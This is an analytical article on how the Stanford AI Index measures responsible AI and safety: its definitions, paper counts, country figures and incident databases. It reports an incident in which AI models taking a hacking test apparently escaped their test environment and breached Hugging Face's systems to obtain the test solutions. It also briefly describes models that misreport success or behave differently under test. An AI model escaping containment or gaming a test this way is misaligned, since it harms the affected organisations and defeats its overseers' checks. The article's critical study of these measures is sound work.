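# Responsible AI and safety coverage in the Stanford AI Index Report

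## What the AI Index is and how it came to cover safety

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It gathers figures on research, technical performance, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Since 2022 its third chapter, now titled "Responsible AI", has covered the ethics of AI systems and, more recently, their safety. Each edition is named for the year it is published but mostly covers the year before, so the 2026 edition, published in April, is mostly about 2025.

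Journalists and policymakers often cite the Index. On its project page, *AI Index*, Stanford HAI points to citations in The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Guardian, hundreds of academic citations, and references by policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. One of the Index's more quotable claims, that responsible AI is not keeping pace with AI capability, comes from the responsible-AI chapter and is listed sixth among the fifteen takeaways in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). This broad claim rests on a handful of numbers, and how well they support it depends on who produced them and what was counted as safety.

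### Who makes it

Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the Index. It began in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford programme for following the effects of AI over a century. He told Stanford News that people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI because they lacked data (*Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*). He recruited Raymond Perrault of SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, as a steering committee. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) gave their mission as "to ground the conversation about AI in data" in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*. The Index is older than its publisher, HAI, which became an institute in 2019. Nine editions have appeared, but none is dated 2020, because the one after the 2019 edition came out in March 2021.

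Eighteen people now sit on the committee, with Perrault and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California as co-chairs. Most are academics, though several have ties to companies that build or sell AI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, James Manyika works at Google, and Juan Carlos Niebles works at both Stanford and Salesforce. In January 2026 Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members. They include Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST. Both contributed to the 2026 chapter on responsible AI.

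A small Stanford staff produces the report under the committee, together with students and outside researchers. Sha Sajadieh edited the 2026 edition, and Nestor Maslej edited the 2025 edition. Both editions disclose the use of ChatGPT and Claude to copy-edit drafts.

HAI relies on philanthropy and invites gifts to the Index directly. The recent editions show their "supporting partners" only as logos, and the most convenient written list is in an unofficial wiki, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*. It names Google, the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys as the funders of the 2026 edition. The chapter examines the safety reporting of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the wiki's list is right, the first two help fund the report, and Anthropic has a co-founder on the committee. The safety benchmark table in *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) included models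 from all three companies. These ties are relevant to HAI's description of the Index as independent, though there is no obvious sign that they softened the text, since the chapter's best-known criticism is of these same companies.

### How an edition comes together

The chapter consists largely of indicators, which are numbers that stand in for things nobody can measure directly. For example, nobody can add up all the harm that AI systems did in a year, so the Index counts the harmful incidents recorded in a public database and treats a rise in that count as information about harm.

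Other indicators depend on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on the same material. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) describes one called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. Each item gives a short context, a question and three possible answers. One answer is a person from a group that a stereotype would suggest, another is a person from a different group, and the third is "Unknown". In the ambiguous version of an item, the context does not settle the question, so a model that names a person is guessing, and the tester can see whether its guesses follow the stereotype.

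Benchmark items stay fixed, which makes scores from different models comparable, but the items also become outdated. Ngo and Sakhaee (2022), in *Technical AI Ethics*, warned that a benchmark from 2017 may have little to do with how people deploy systems in 2022, and that some leaderboards are easy to game. They contrasted benchmarks with diagnostic metrics, which measure how a particular system treats a particular group of people in use. They wrote that companies may run such checks widely in private, but no leaderboard rewards them for publishing the results. Later editions put this problem at the centre of the chapter.

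Developers publish many of their own test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A benchmark score appears there if the developer chose to run the test and publish the result.

The Index staff compile some of the chapter's counts and take the rest from other organizations. The table below shows the main indicators, with results from Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), except for the number of papers, which is Reuel's figure from the year before.

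| Indicator | Who gathers the data | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on responsible AI | AI Index staff | Leading AI conferences accepted 1,278 in 2024, up from 992 in 2023 |
| AI incidents | Human editors at the AI Incident Database; an automated news monitor at the OECD | The AI Incident Database recorded 362 for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 |
| Reporting table (models against benchmarks) | AI Index staff, from what developers publish | Nearly all leading developers publish capability scores, few publish responsible-AI scores |
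| Republished safety scores | The organisations behind benchmarks such as HELM Safety and AILuminate | Models do well in ordinary use and worse when testers try to get around their safeguards |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Outside academic researchers | The average developer scored 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 |
| Company survey | McKinsey & Company | The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% |

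Borrowing data on this scale is normal for a statistical annual with a small staff, and the line under each chart names the source. But the chapter inherits each supplier's definitions and gaps, and a change of supplier can look like a change in the world. The 2023 and 2025 editions, for example, took their incidents from different repositories. Some suppliers also work on the chapter itself. Stanford HAI lists eighteen contributors to the 2026 chapter, and five of them also appear in its list of data providers from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. That is not evidence that the survey is slanted, but the five are not disinterested outsiders.

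### The chapter from 2017 to 2026

The AI Index did not originally have a heading for safety. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), the first edition, measured the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, and technical performance, such as how well computers recognise images or prove theorems. It also included "derivative measures", which relate one trend to another.

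By 2021 ethics had a chapter to itself. In 2020 the staff had asked more than 140 readers what to improve, and better data on diversity and ethics was among the main requests, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) records. Readers got a short Chapter 5, Stanford HAI's *Ethical Challenges of AI Applications* (2021), whose writers admitted surprise at "how little data there is on this topic". What they could find were mostly counts of people talking about ethics:

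- 117 documents setting out principles for AI, published between 2015 and 2020
- 3,047 news articles on AI ethics from 2020
- titles of conference papers that contained ethics-related words
- a survey on ethics teaching, which 18 of 73 universities completed

The word list for the paper titles included "security", "privacy", "fooling" and "sentience", but not "safety", which appeared only in the news search terms, as part of the phrase "safety and security". The chapter's writers wanted more concrete numbers because they thought policymakers find it easier to "manage what they can measure".

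In 2022 the subject moved up to Chapter 3 under a new title, "Technical AI Ethics", with text by Helen Ngo and Ellie Sakhaee. Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index* (2022) identifies Sakhaee as a programme manager at Microsoft. Ngo and Sakhaee shifted the focus from discussion of ethics to tests of models. They counted the published metrics for fairness and bias and reported how language models did on tests of stereotyping, truthfulness and toxicity, meaning language rude enough to drive someone out of a conversation. They considered two kinds of harm from bias. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or denies a group an opportunity or resource, and representation harm occurs when it reinforces stereotypes. Their chapter had no section on attacks against models, on their misuse or on systems that escape human control.

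Ngo wrote the 2023 chapter alone and kept the title. She added a section on AI incidents and material on chatbots, image generators and AI ethics in China. Several of the older stereotype tests no longer had their own sections. A short feature on how users trick ChatGPT into serving harmful purposes was the closest precursor to the later safety pages.

The chapter was first titled "Responsible AI" in 2024, when Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, led it. It now covered privacy, data governance, transparency, explainability, fairness, security and safety. It also included a section on elections, along with results from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The complaint that developers lack a common standard for responsible-AI testing first appeared in this edition. In an interview for AIwire's *Stanford HAI AI Index Report* (2024),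 Reuel said that general-purpose models are hard to evaluate as a whole because nobody can write a test for every possible use.

Reuel is also the named author of the 2025 text. Its "Security and Safety" section reported scores from two new benchmarks, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, and summarized two research papers, and a closing part covered AI agents and election misinformation. The 2026 edition credits the chapter to its eighteen contributors. Its list of contents no longer includes AI agents, election misinformation or AIR-Bench. Stanford HAI added the AILuminate benchmark, a survey of government AI safety institutes, pages on AI companions and on languages other than English, and a section on cases where improving one quality of a model damages another.

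Much of this growth came as new data became available. The Foundation Model Transparency Index was released in October 2023 and appeared in the next edition. HELM Safety was released in late 2024 and appeared in the 2025 edition. So a topic's absence from the chapter is weak evidence about its importance, since it may only mean that nobody had yet published a dataset the staff could chart.

### What counts as responsible AI, and as safety

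Stanford HAI defines responsible AI as the practices and governance mechanisms meant to ensure that AI systems are safe, fair and beneficial and perform as intended. This definition covers nearly everything one might want from a system, so the categories used in practice matter more. In 2025, Reuel used four categories: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, fairness, and security and safety. The 2026 edition has fourteen dimensions in three layers.

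| Layer in 2026 | Dimensions | Place in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Core function and behaviours: what systems should achieve | Privacy, explainability, fairness and bias, factuality and truthfulness, data stewardship, environmental sustainability, validity and reliability, autonomy and human agency, transparency and auditability | Mostly the categories for privacy, transparency and fairness; Reuel left sustainability and reliability to other parts of the report |
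| System integrity and risk controls: how people manage risks | Security, safety, robustness | Security and safety |
| Governance, accountability and enforcement: who answers for the outcome | Accountability and liability, human oversight and contestability | No category of its own |

The new scheme changed the evidence less than the table suggests. Four consecutive sections of the 2026 chapter still cover data governance for privacy; fairness and bias; transparency; and security and safety. These are the 2025 topics with slightly different labels. Robustness and contestability have no section of their own. Stanford HAI concedes that there is little data on where actual AI systems fall on these dimensions. The three layers are best read as a way of organizing concerns, most of which still have no numerical measure.

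The definition of safety changed more. In 2025 safety and security shared a definition that covered hacking, misuse and model faults: "The integrity of AI systems against threats, minimizing harm from misuse", together with "inherent safety risks like reliability concerns" and the management of safety-critical systems. The 2026 edition separates the two. Security now covers cyber threats and misuse. Safety is defined as a procedure, which starts by having someone "specify normal behaviors and affected systems" and then analyse what happens outside those bounds. The procedure also includes detecting, managing and repairing risks, including those to people's physical and mental well-being, the environment, political systems and human rights. The report's example is an industrial control system that falls back to manual control when its readings stray too far. The new definition is more precise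 than the 2025 wording and matches how engineers of plants and aircraft understand safety.

Neither definition mentions alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. Deception, for example, has no clear place in the 2025 scheme. A model might fail at a task and report success, or behave well when it recognises a test and differently when it does not. The closest category is "inherent safety risks", but the example given there is reliability, and a model can be reliable and still deceive.

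The 2026 scheme covers more of the problem, but divides it among several categories. Factuality and truthfulness includes avoiding misleading statements and being honest about uncertainty. Autonomy and human agency rules out undue manipulation of people, and auditability requires that authorised inspectors can verify that a system operated as intended. The safety procedure would also apply, but it depends on observers being able to tell normal behaviour from abnormal, which they cannot do if a model behaves normally only under observation.

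Deception is harder to measure than to classify. A simple factuality benchmark compares a model's answers with known facts, so it gives the same mark to a false statement made in ignorance and one made to mislead. The 2025 reporting table did list two tests that come closer, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to talk another into handing over money or saying a particular word. These tests measure how well a model manipulates when a tester tells it to, but not whether it would deceive anyone unprompted, which is what alignment researchers worry about most.

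The chapter covers alignment research under its security and safety heading, where Reuel summarised research on "Beyond Shallow Safety Alignment". Figures for "security and safety" in the Index are therefore likely to combine alignment research with work on cyberattacks, misuse and unreliability.

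## How the Index counts responsible-AI papers

The Index staff's own count of responsible-AI papers is a proxy for how much attention researchers give the subject. It does not measure whether their work makes systems safer. The count has risen every year since the series began, from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025.

### From conference website to chart

AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences rather than in journals, and the staff look at six annual conferences. Four are large and general: AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The other two are small and specialised. AIES covers AI, ethics and society, and FAccT covers fairness, accountability and transparency.

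In the appendix to the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI describes the method, which has four steps:

1. The staff scrape the conference websites, or the repositories that hold the papers.
2. They pick out every paper that contains at least one of 62 keywords. The keywords fall into four subtopics: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, security, and transparency and explainability.
3. They check whether the matching papers really belong to the subtopic.
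4. They count the papers that remain. A paper can belong to several subtopics.

Suppose ICLR accepts a paper on a red teaming method (a staged attack to find weaknesses) that makes a chatbot reveal its training data, with differential privacy as a proposed defence. "Red teaming" is a security keyword and "differential privacy" is a privacy keyword. If the paper passes the check, it counts once in the overall total, once under security and safety, and once under privacy. The staff also assign papers to countries, but they don't explain how in either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

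The third step has changed. For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI had people verify the papers that the search found. For the 2026 edition, people verified only the papers with the most ambiguous keywords, and a language model labelled the rest from their titles and abstracts. The appendix doesn't name the model or give its error rate.

The yearly totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the two editions, so the staff probably did not recheck the older papers with the new method. If so, the reported growth of 19% in 2025 compares a year checked by people with a year checked largely by a machine. This could have inflated the growth or hidden some of it, depending on whether the model accepts more or fewer papers than people would, and no published test shows which happened.

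### What the keywords catch and what they miss

Some keywords have more than one meaning. In statistics, "discrimination" also means telling two classes apart. "Safety" appears in papers on drug side effects, and "causality" appears in medical statistics unrelated to explaining an AI system. The check should remove the most obvious errors. It may not remove a paper about catching credit-card fraud, because "fraud detection" is on the security list, even though such a paper uses AI to prevent a threat and doesn't treat AI as the threat.

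The omissions are harder to fix, because the checkers in step three see only the papers that the search has found. The keyword list has no entry for alignment, deception, misuse or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Many papers on these subjects will also use the word "safety" or "attacks" somewhere, so the number missed could depend heavily on whether the staff search titles, abstracts or full texts. The appendices leave this out. The 2025 edition summarised four technical papers on the safety of language models and AI agents, and only "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" has a keyword in its title. A search of titles alone would have missed the other three, including one on how a single image can jailbreak a million agents.

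The keyword lists include "safety", "security" and "transparency" on their own, but "privacy" and "fairness" only within longer terms such as "data privacy" and "group fairness". Applied literally, the lists would match a broader range of papers on security than on fairness. But the staff may not have applied them literally, since Stanford HAI gives "bias" as an example of an ambiguous keyword even though the printed lists don't include "bias" on its own.

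Another problem is that the staff count interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as transparency research. Many researchers who do this work see it as safety research.

The count also leaves out papers published outside the six conferences. Stanford HAI acknowledged in 2025 that its privacy figures are probably too low because some privacy papers go to specialised events such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The same must be true of security papers. Two of the six conferences are devoted to ethics and fairness and none to security, which biases the comparison between subtopics.

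The count also excludes preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, all of which safety researchers use heavily. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an independent count posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives some idea of what conferences leave out. It found 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. Only nine were about control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Five were about model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Both topics are active among safety researchers, but an annual report based on conference papers will show little of that work.

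### The totals and the subtopics

The yearly figures below come from the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Year | All responsible-AI papers | Privacy and data governance | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability | Security and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 39 | 57 | 89 | 162 |
| 2020 | 489 | 124 | 98 | 134 | 168 |
| 2021 | 644 | 150 | 150 | 189 | 215 |
| 2022 | 696 | 92 | 169 | 231 | 285 |
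| 2023 | 992 | 213 | 212 | 393 | 276 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 186 | 408 | 355 | 521 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 248 | 462 | 405 | 641 |

The counts for the four subtopics in 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the total number of papers, because some papers are counted under more than one subtopic. If no paper is counted under more than two, then 235 papers, or 15% of the total, have two subtopics. In 2019 the excess was 18, or about 5%. The subtopic counts have therefore grown somewhat faster than the number of papers, and adding them together would exaggerate the growth of the field.

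Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 chapter that security and safety "has become the largest and fastest growing area" of responsible-AI research. It had the most papers, 641, but it was also the largest subtopic in every earlier year except 2023, when transparency overtook it.

Whether the claim that security and safety is the "fastest growing" subtopic holds depends on the measure and the starting year. Security and safety added 120 papers in 2025, more than any other subtopic, but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% against 23%. Both figures appear in the same paragraph as the claim. Since 2019, security and safety has grown the slowest of the four subtopics, about fourfold, while fairness has grown about eightfold from a much smaller base. The claim does hold in percentage terms from 2023, as security and safety has more than doubled since then and narrowly outgrown fairness.

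That start date makes the growth look larger, though, because the number of security and safety papers was low in 2023. Subtopic counts vary widely from year to year. Privacy fell from 150 papers to 92 in 2022, more than doubled the next year and then fell again. Much of the last drop came from NeurIPS, where privacy papers fell from 160 in 2023 to 71 in 2024. Such a change could reflect what researchers were working on, what reviewers preferred or how the search performed. One year's growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a trend in any subtopic.

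### Growth in a growing field

The conferences have been growing fast, so a rising count doesn't show that responsible AI is taking up more of researchers' attention. Measuring that requires the share of papers about responsible AI.

The two editions describe this share differently. In 2025 Stanford HAI called it accepted responsible-AI papers relative to total submissions, and in 2026 a share of total accepted work. The arithmetic supports the second description. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 8,905 papers in 2024 and usually accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so they must have received nearly 30,000 submissions or more. The lowest of the three shares that Stanford HAI reported for them was 7.56%. If that were a share of submissions, these three conferences would have accepted more than 2,200 responsible-AI papers, but the staff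 found only 1,278 at all six conferences.

The shares fell at five of the six conferences in 2025 and barely moved at the sixth.

| Conference | Responsible-AI share, 2024 | Responsible-AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 13.36% | 8.00% |
| NeurIPS | 9.02% | 7.98% |
| ICML | 8.24% | 7.65% |
| ICLR | 7.56% | 7.62% |
| AIES | 63.33% | 54.68% |
| FAccT | 69.14% | 67.43% |

The number of responsible-AI papers rose by 19% in 2025, while the number of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 38%, to 12,249. Responsible-AI papers had also grown more slowly the year before, by 28.8% compared with about 35% for accepted papers at the same three conferences. The 2025 edition listed "RAI gains attention from academic researchers" among its chapter highlights because of that 28.8% rise.

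In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports the shares directly after the totals and describes the share at the four general conferences as "flat since 2019", apart from the fall at AAAI. This is wrong for individual conferences. The 2025 edition reported that the share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% to 9.0% between 2023 and 2024, while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%.

Responsible-AI research looks roughly flat as a share of the whole field. A rough way to check is to divide the Index's total for each year by the number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The result isn't a true share, because the Index's total also covers three other conferences, but it shows the direction. For every 100 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the number of responsible-AI papers the Index counted rose from 12.2 in 2019 to 15.0 in 2023, then fell to 12.4 in 2025.

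Over the whole period, responsible-AI papers increased 4.6-fold, from 329 to 1,521, while all accepted papers increased 4.5-fold. Bigger conferences can therefore account for nearly all of the growth in responsible-AI papers. Their nearly constant share of accepted papers is more consistent than their rising totals with the Index's broader claim that responsible AI isn't keeping pace with capability, although the other papers aren't all about capability.

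### Other counts of safety papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of keywords. The model classified all 55,794 papers accepted by the three conferences into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. One class was AI safety, meaning risks from advanced models and from misalignment. Fairness, general reliability and explainability went into other classes.

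The classifier's count grew about eightyfold from 2019 to 2025, while the Index's grew fourfold. In 2019 the Index counted 162 security and safety papers at six conferences, and the classifier found nine safety papers at three. In 2024 the Index counted 521 and the classifier 370. In 2025 the classifier found 744, more than the Index's 641, despite covering half as many conferences.

The two counts differ mainly because they cover different research. The Index's category includes attacks on AI systems of all kinds, which researchers were already writing about in 2019. The classifier counted work on the risks of advanced models, and these conferences had hardly any of it until recently. It also counted research that the Index files elsewhere or has no keyword for. The classifier's two largest subdomains are interpretability, with 657 papers over the whole period, and alignment training, with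 457. As a measure of research on misaligned or uncontrollable AI, the Index's count starts too high and shows far too little growth.

The shares are also hard to reconcile. The classifier labelled 6.1% of the papers accepted at the three conferences in 2025 as safety. The Index found between 7.6% and 8.0% at the same conferences for responsible AI as a whole, which also includes fairness and privacy. Either the keyword search misses many relevant papers or the classifier labels too many papers as safety, and quite possibly both. The post acknowledges that the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy, but it publishes the classifier's reasoning and full instructions, so anyone can check how a particular paper was labelled.

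The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, searched much more broadly. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles were published from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% over the period. ETO wrote a deliberately broad definition of safety and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit it. The model searched a collection that held 260 million scholarly articles at the time of ETO's first analysis, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The search covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and ETO warns that the model produces some false positives.

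A later update, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and implies around 56,000 articles. Over the same six years, the Index counted 1,627 papers on security and safety, or about one for every 35 of ETO's. Most of this gap must come from the choice of venues, since the Index's six conferences are a tiny part of the world's scholarly output. ETO's broader definition also adds to the gap.

Neither total is the only correct one. ETO's *How we define AI safety* notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories, so anyone counting papers has to decide what belongs. Yet ETO reaches a conclusion similar to what the Index's shares suggest. Safety research has grown quickly, but AI research has grown too, and safety made up only about 2% of it.

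### The country reversal

The strangest figures in this part of the chapter are those for countries.

| Country | 2024, as published in the 2025 edition | 2024, as published in the 2026 edition | 2025, as published in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |

In the 2026 edition's figures, the United States went from publishing more than twice as many responsible-AI papers as China to fewer than half as many in one year. The American count fell by exactly half. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in overall AI publications and citations. That lead explains little, because China's lead in publications is not new. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, whose analysis ran to 2022, already showed China ahead on output, and the Index still showed the United States far ahead on responsible AI two years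 later.

A change of method is an obvious possible explanation, and there are signs of one. Between the two editions, the 2024 figures rose by 18% for the United States and 20% for China, but the total number of papers and the four subtopic counts for that year did not change. The staff therefore appear to have kept the same papers and assigned them to countries differently.

It is unclear what they changed. They may have used better data on where authors work, or counted more of each paper's authors. They may also have counted papers once for every subtopic, which would have raised the 2024 total by 15%. The counts for the ten leading countries in 2025 add up to 1,811, but the total is only 1,521 papers, so at least some papers with authors in several countries count more than once. The rest of the counting rule is unknown.

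None of these possibilities explains the reversal by itself. The 2026 edition contains both the revised 2024 figures and the 2025 figures, and a change applied to both years would not halve one country's count. The switch to a language model for checking papers is documented, but the model would have had to reject American papers and admit Chinese ones on a large scale to produce this result. An error in the data or a different procedure for 2025 alone is also possible.

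Much of the shift may also be real. ETO's figures show that China was catching up quickly from 2019 to 2024, when safety articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% and those with American authors by 66%. But the United States still had far more articles over those six years, 11,829 against 6,772, and the growth rates suggest a gradual overtaking, not a collapse in American output within twelve months. ETO's data stop before 2025, so they can't confirm what happened that year.

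ETO's country figures have changed for reasons that probably have little to do with research. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, 30% of safety articles (about 13,500 of 45,000) had American authors. The later update lowered the share to 21% and the number to 11,829, even though it dropped 2018 and added 2024, a year with more research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which is a likely cause. If better affiliation data can lower a country's share by nine points, an undocumented change at the Index could also have a large effect.

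The cause of the reversal will remain unclear until Stanford HAI publishes its rule for assigning papers or recounts both years the same way. The figures are a poor basis for saying that China has overtaken the United States in responsible AI. ETO advises against using even its own better-documented counts alone to judge which countries are ahead.

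## Incident counts from news databases and company surveys

Paper counts track what researchers study, but not what goes wrong when people use AI. For that, the Index relies on databases that collect news reports of AI incidents and on surveys in which companies report their own. Incidents rose steeply in the databases but barely rose in the main company survey. Much of the difference comes from how each source counts incidents.

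### From press report to database entry

A recent event shows how the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), the Index's main source, decide what goes in.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the models were taking an internal test of hacking skills when they got past the limits of their test environment. They allegedly entered Hugging Face's systems and accessed solutions to the test. The breach came too late for the 2026 edition, but both incident databases that the Index uses recorded it.

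Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the procedure. Someone submits a news article or official document through a web form, with its date and full text. An editor then searches the existing entries. If the event is already there, the new document joins that entry as a further report. If it isn't, the editor asks five questions:

1. Did a specific event take place, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
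2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did the event cause harm, or come credibly close?
5. Is the evidence good enough?

The third question editors ask is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The Hugging Face breach passes easily because an AI agent carried it out and the victim reported it.

The database's editors normally leave out failures that stay inside testing, and they count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but a robot that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Under these rules, the database would probably have no entry for the breakout if OpenAI's containment had stopped it. The count therefore leaves out many cases in which a model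 tried something dangerous and the safeguards worked.

Once an event qualifies, the editor writes a title and a short description, chooses a date, and names the alleged developer, the deployer and the parties harmed. The Hugging Face entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. The editor inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account of that weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack began two days earlier.

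The entry holds twelve reports, including company statements and articles from The Guardian and The Washington Post. They all concern one event, so they count as one incident in the total. A later lawsuit or official investigation would normally go in the same entry.

### How the OECD monitor recorded the same breach

The Index's second source, the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), uses software rather than editors at this stage to collect articles from news outlets in many languages and group those that seem to describe the same event. An AI system summarizes each event and explains why it is an incident, meaning that harm occurred, or a hazard, meaning that harm could have occurred. Stanford HAI's chart includes only the incidents.

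The monitor has at least two records of the Hugging Face breach. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from 20 July, describes an attack by an unnamed agent. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), from 25 July, covers the same attack after OpenAI had identified the agent as its own. Both records classify the event as an AI incident, so the breach will be counted twice unless someone merges them.

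This one example can't show how often the monitor counts an event more than once. If it did so equally often every year, the totals would be too high but the trend would be right. But the trend could also be wrong if duplication grows with press coverage, because a story that develops over several weeks gives the software more chances to count a new detail as a new event.

Stanford HAI says the AIID's manual process produces better records but is slower and favours English-language media and high-profile cases. The OECD's automated monitor covers much more of the world's press, but nobody checks each record before it enters the count.

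### The Index's totals and their revisions

The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents for January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The AIID recorded 362 for all of 2025, or about 30 a month, so the OECD monitor's average is roughly eleven times as high.

*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 AIID incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before. The total rose 55% to 362 in 2025. Growth therefore looks almost constant, but the two percentages probably have different kinds of baseline.

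Where they can, AIID editors date an incident by when it happened rather than when they enter it. Totals for past years therefore keep growing as editors add older cases, and both editions of the Index include a footnote warning about this. An increase of 56.4% to 233 in 2024 implies that the 2023 total was about 149 when Reuel made the comparison, but the 2024 edition had reported only 123 incidents for 2023. Reuel thus compared a new total for 2024 with a 2023 total that editors had been adding to for an extra year.

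The 2026 edition, by contrast, gives the total for 2024 as 233, the same as first published. Either the database editors had made no net change to the 2024 count since then, or the Index staff reused the old figure.

The fairest comparison uses the first published total for each year, because incidents from each year had about the same time to be added. Those totals are 123, 233 and 362, so growth slowed from 89% in 2024 to 55% in 2025. If the 2024 total has since grown by about a fifth, as the 2023 total did, it is now about 280, and the 2025 total is only 28% higher. That second comparison understates growth in 2025, because the 2025 total will also rise.

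Comparisons with older editions are even less reliable, because the 2023 edition used a different repository, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents, so its totals are higher. It had 260 entries for 2021, while the AIID has fewer than 100. A reader comparing the 2023 and 2025 editions could conclude that incidents fell from 260 in 2021 to 233 in 2024, but this would be a mistake because the first figure comes from AIAAIC and the second from the AIID.

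Stanford HAI now keeps the AIID as its main source because it considers the database reliable and its records stable. That is a good reason to stay with one source, but the totals still depend on when staff download the data.

### Why a count is not a rate

More incidents need not mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

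**reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports**

The databases give only the number of reported incidents. Determining whether AI has become safer per use would also require knowing how the amount of use and the share of incidents reported have changed.

For example, suppose people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the same share of incidents was reported in both years. Reported incidents rose by a factor of 1.55 (362/233), so incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78). The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

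| Change in use | Change in the reported share | Implied change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Up by half | None | Up 4% |
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up by half | Down 48% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

These rows are illustrations, not estimates. They show that the same two totals could occur whether AI became much safer or much more dangerous per use.

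Reuel wrote that the count likely rose in 2024 because people were using AI more and were more aware of its effects, and that greater familiarity might also lead them to report more incidents. Stanford HAI warns about gaps in coverage when discussing the 2025 figures but doesn't repeat this explanation. Laws that require developers to report incidents could also raise the count, even if the systems hadn't changed, because a larger share of incidents would be reported.

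The 2026 edition presents the rise in incidents under the claim that responsible-AI benchmarking is "not keeping up with AI advances and deployments". But if deployment doubled while incidents rose by 55%, incidents grew more slowly than deployment. The count can show that more harm is reaching the press, but showing that safety is falling behind use would also require measuring use.

Aviation has a better measure, which adjusts fatalities for passenger miles. By that measure, fatalities have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. AI has no equivalent of the passenger mile, because it would make little sense to add together chatbot messages, driverless car journeys and automated loan decisions. Separate incident rates for each kind of system would be more informative, and for driverless cars, at least, the rate could be based on distance.

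Even a reliable overall rate could mislead if people moved from safer uses to riskier ones. Suppose chatbots cause one incident per million uses, agents cause ten, and agents account for a tenth of all use. The average is 1.9 incidents per million uses. If both rates then halve but agents grow to half of all use, the average rises to 2.75.

Stanford HAI observes that incident counts in the AIID and the OECD monitor have both risen sharply, despite the databases' different methods. This agreement makes it less likely that the increase comes from a quirk of one database, such as a change in its editors' practices. But both databases depend heavily on the press, so both counts would also rise if journalists became more interested in AI. The agreement therefore does little to show whether harm has increased or only reporting has.

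### Severity and the unit of counting

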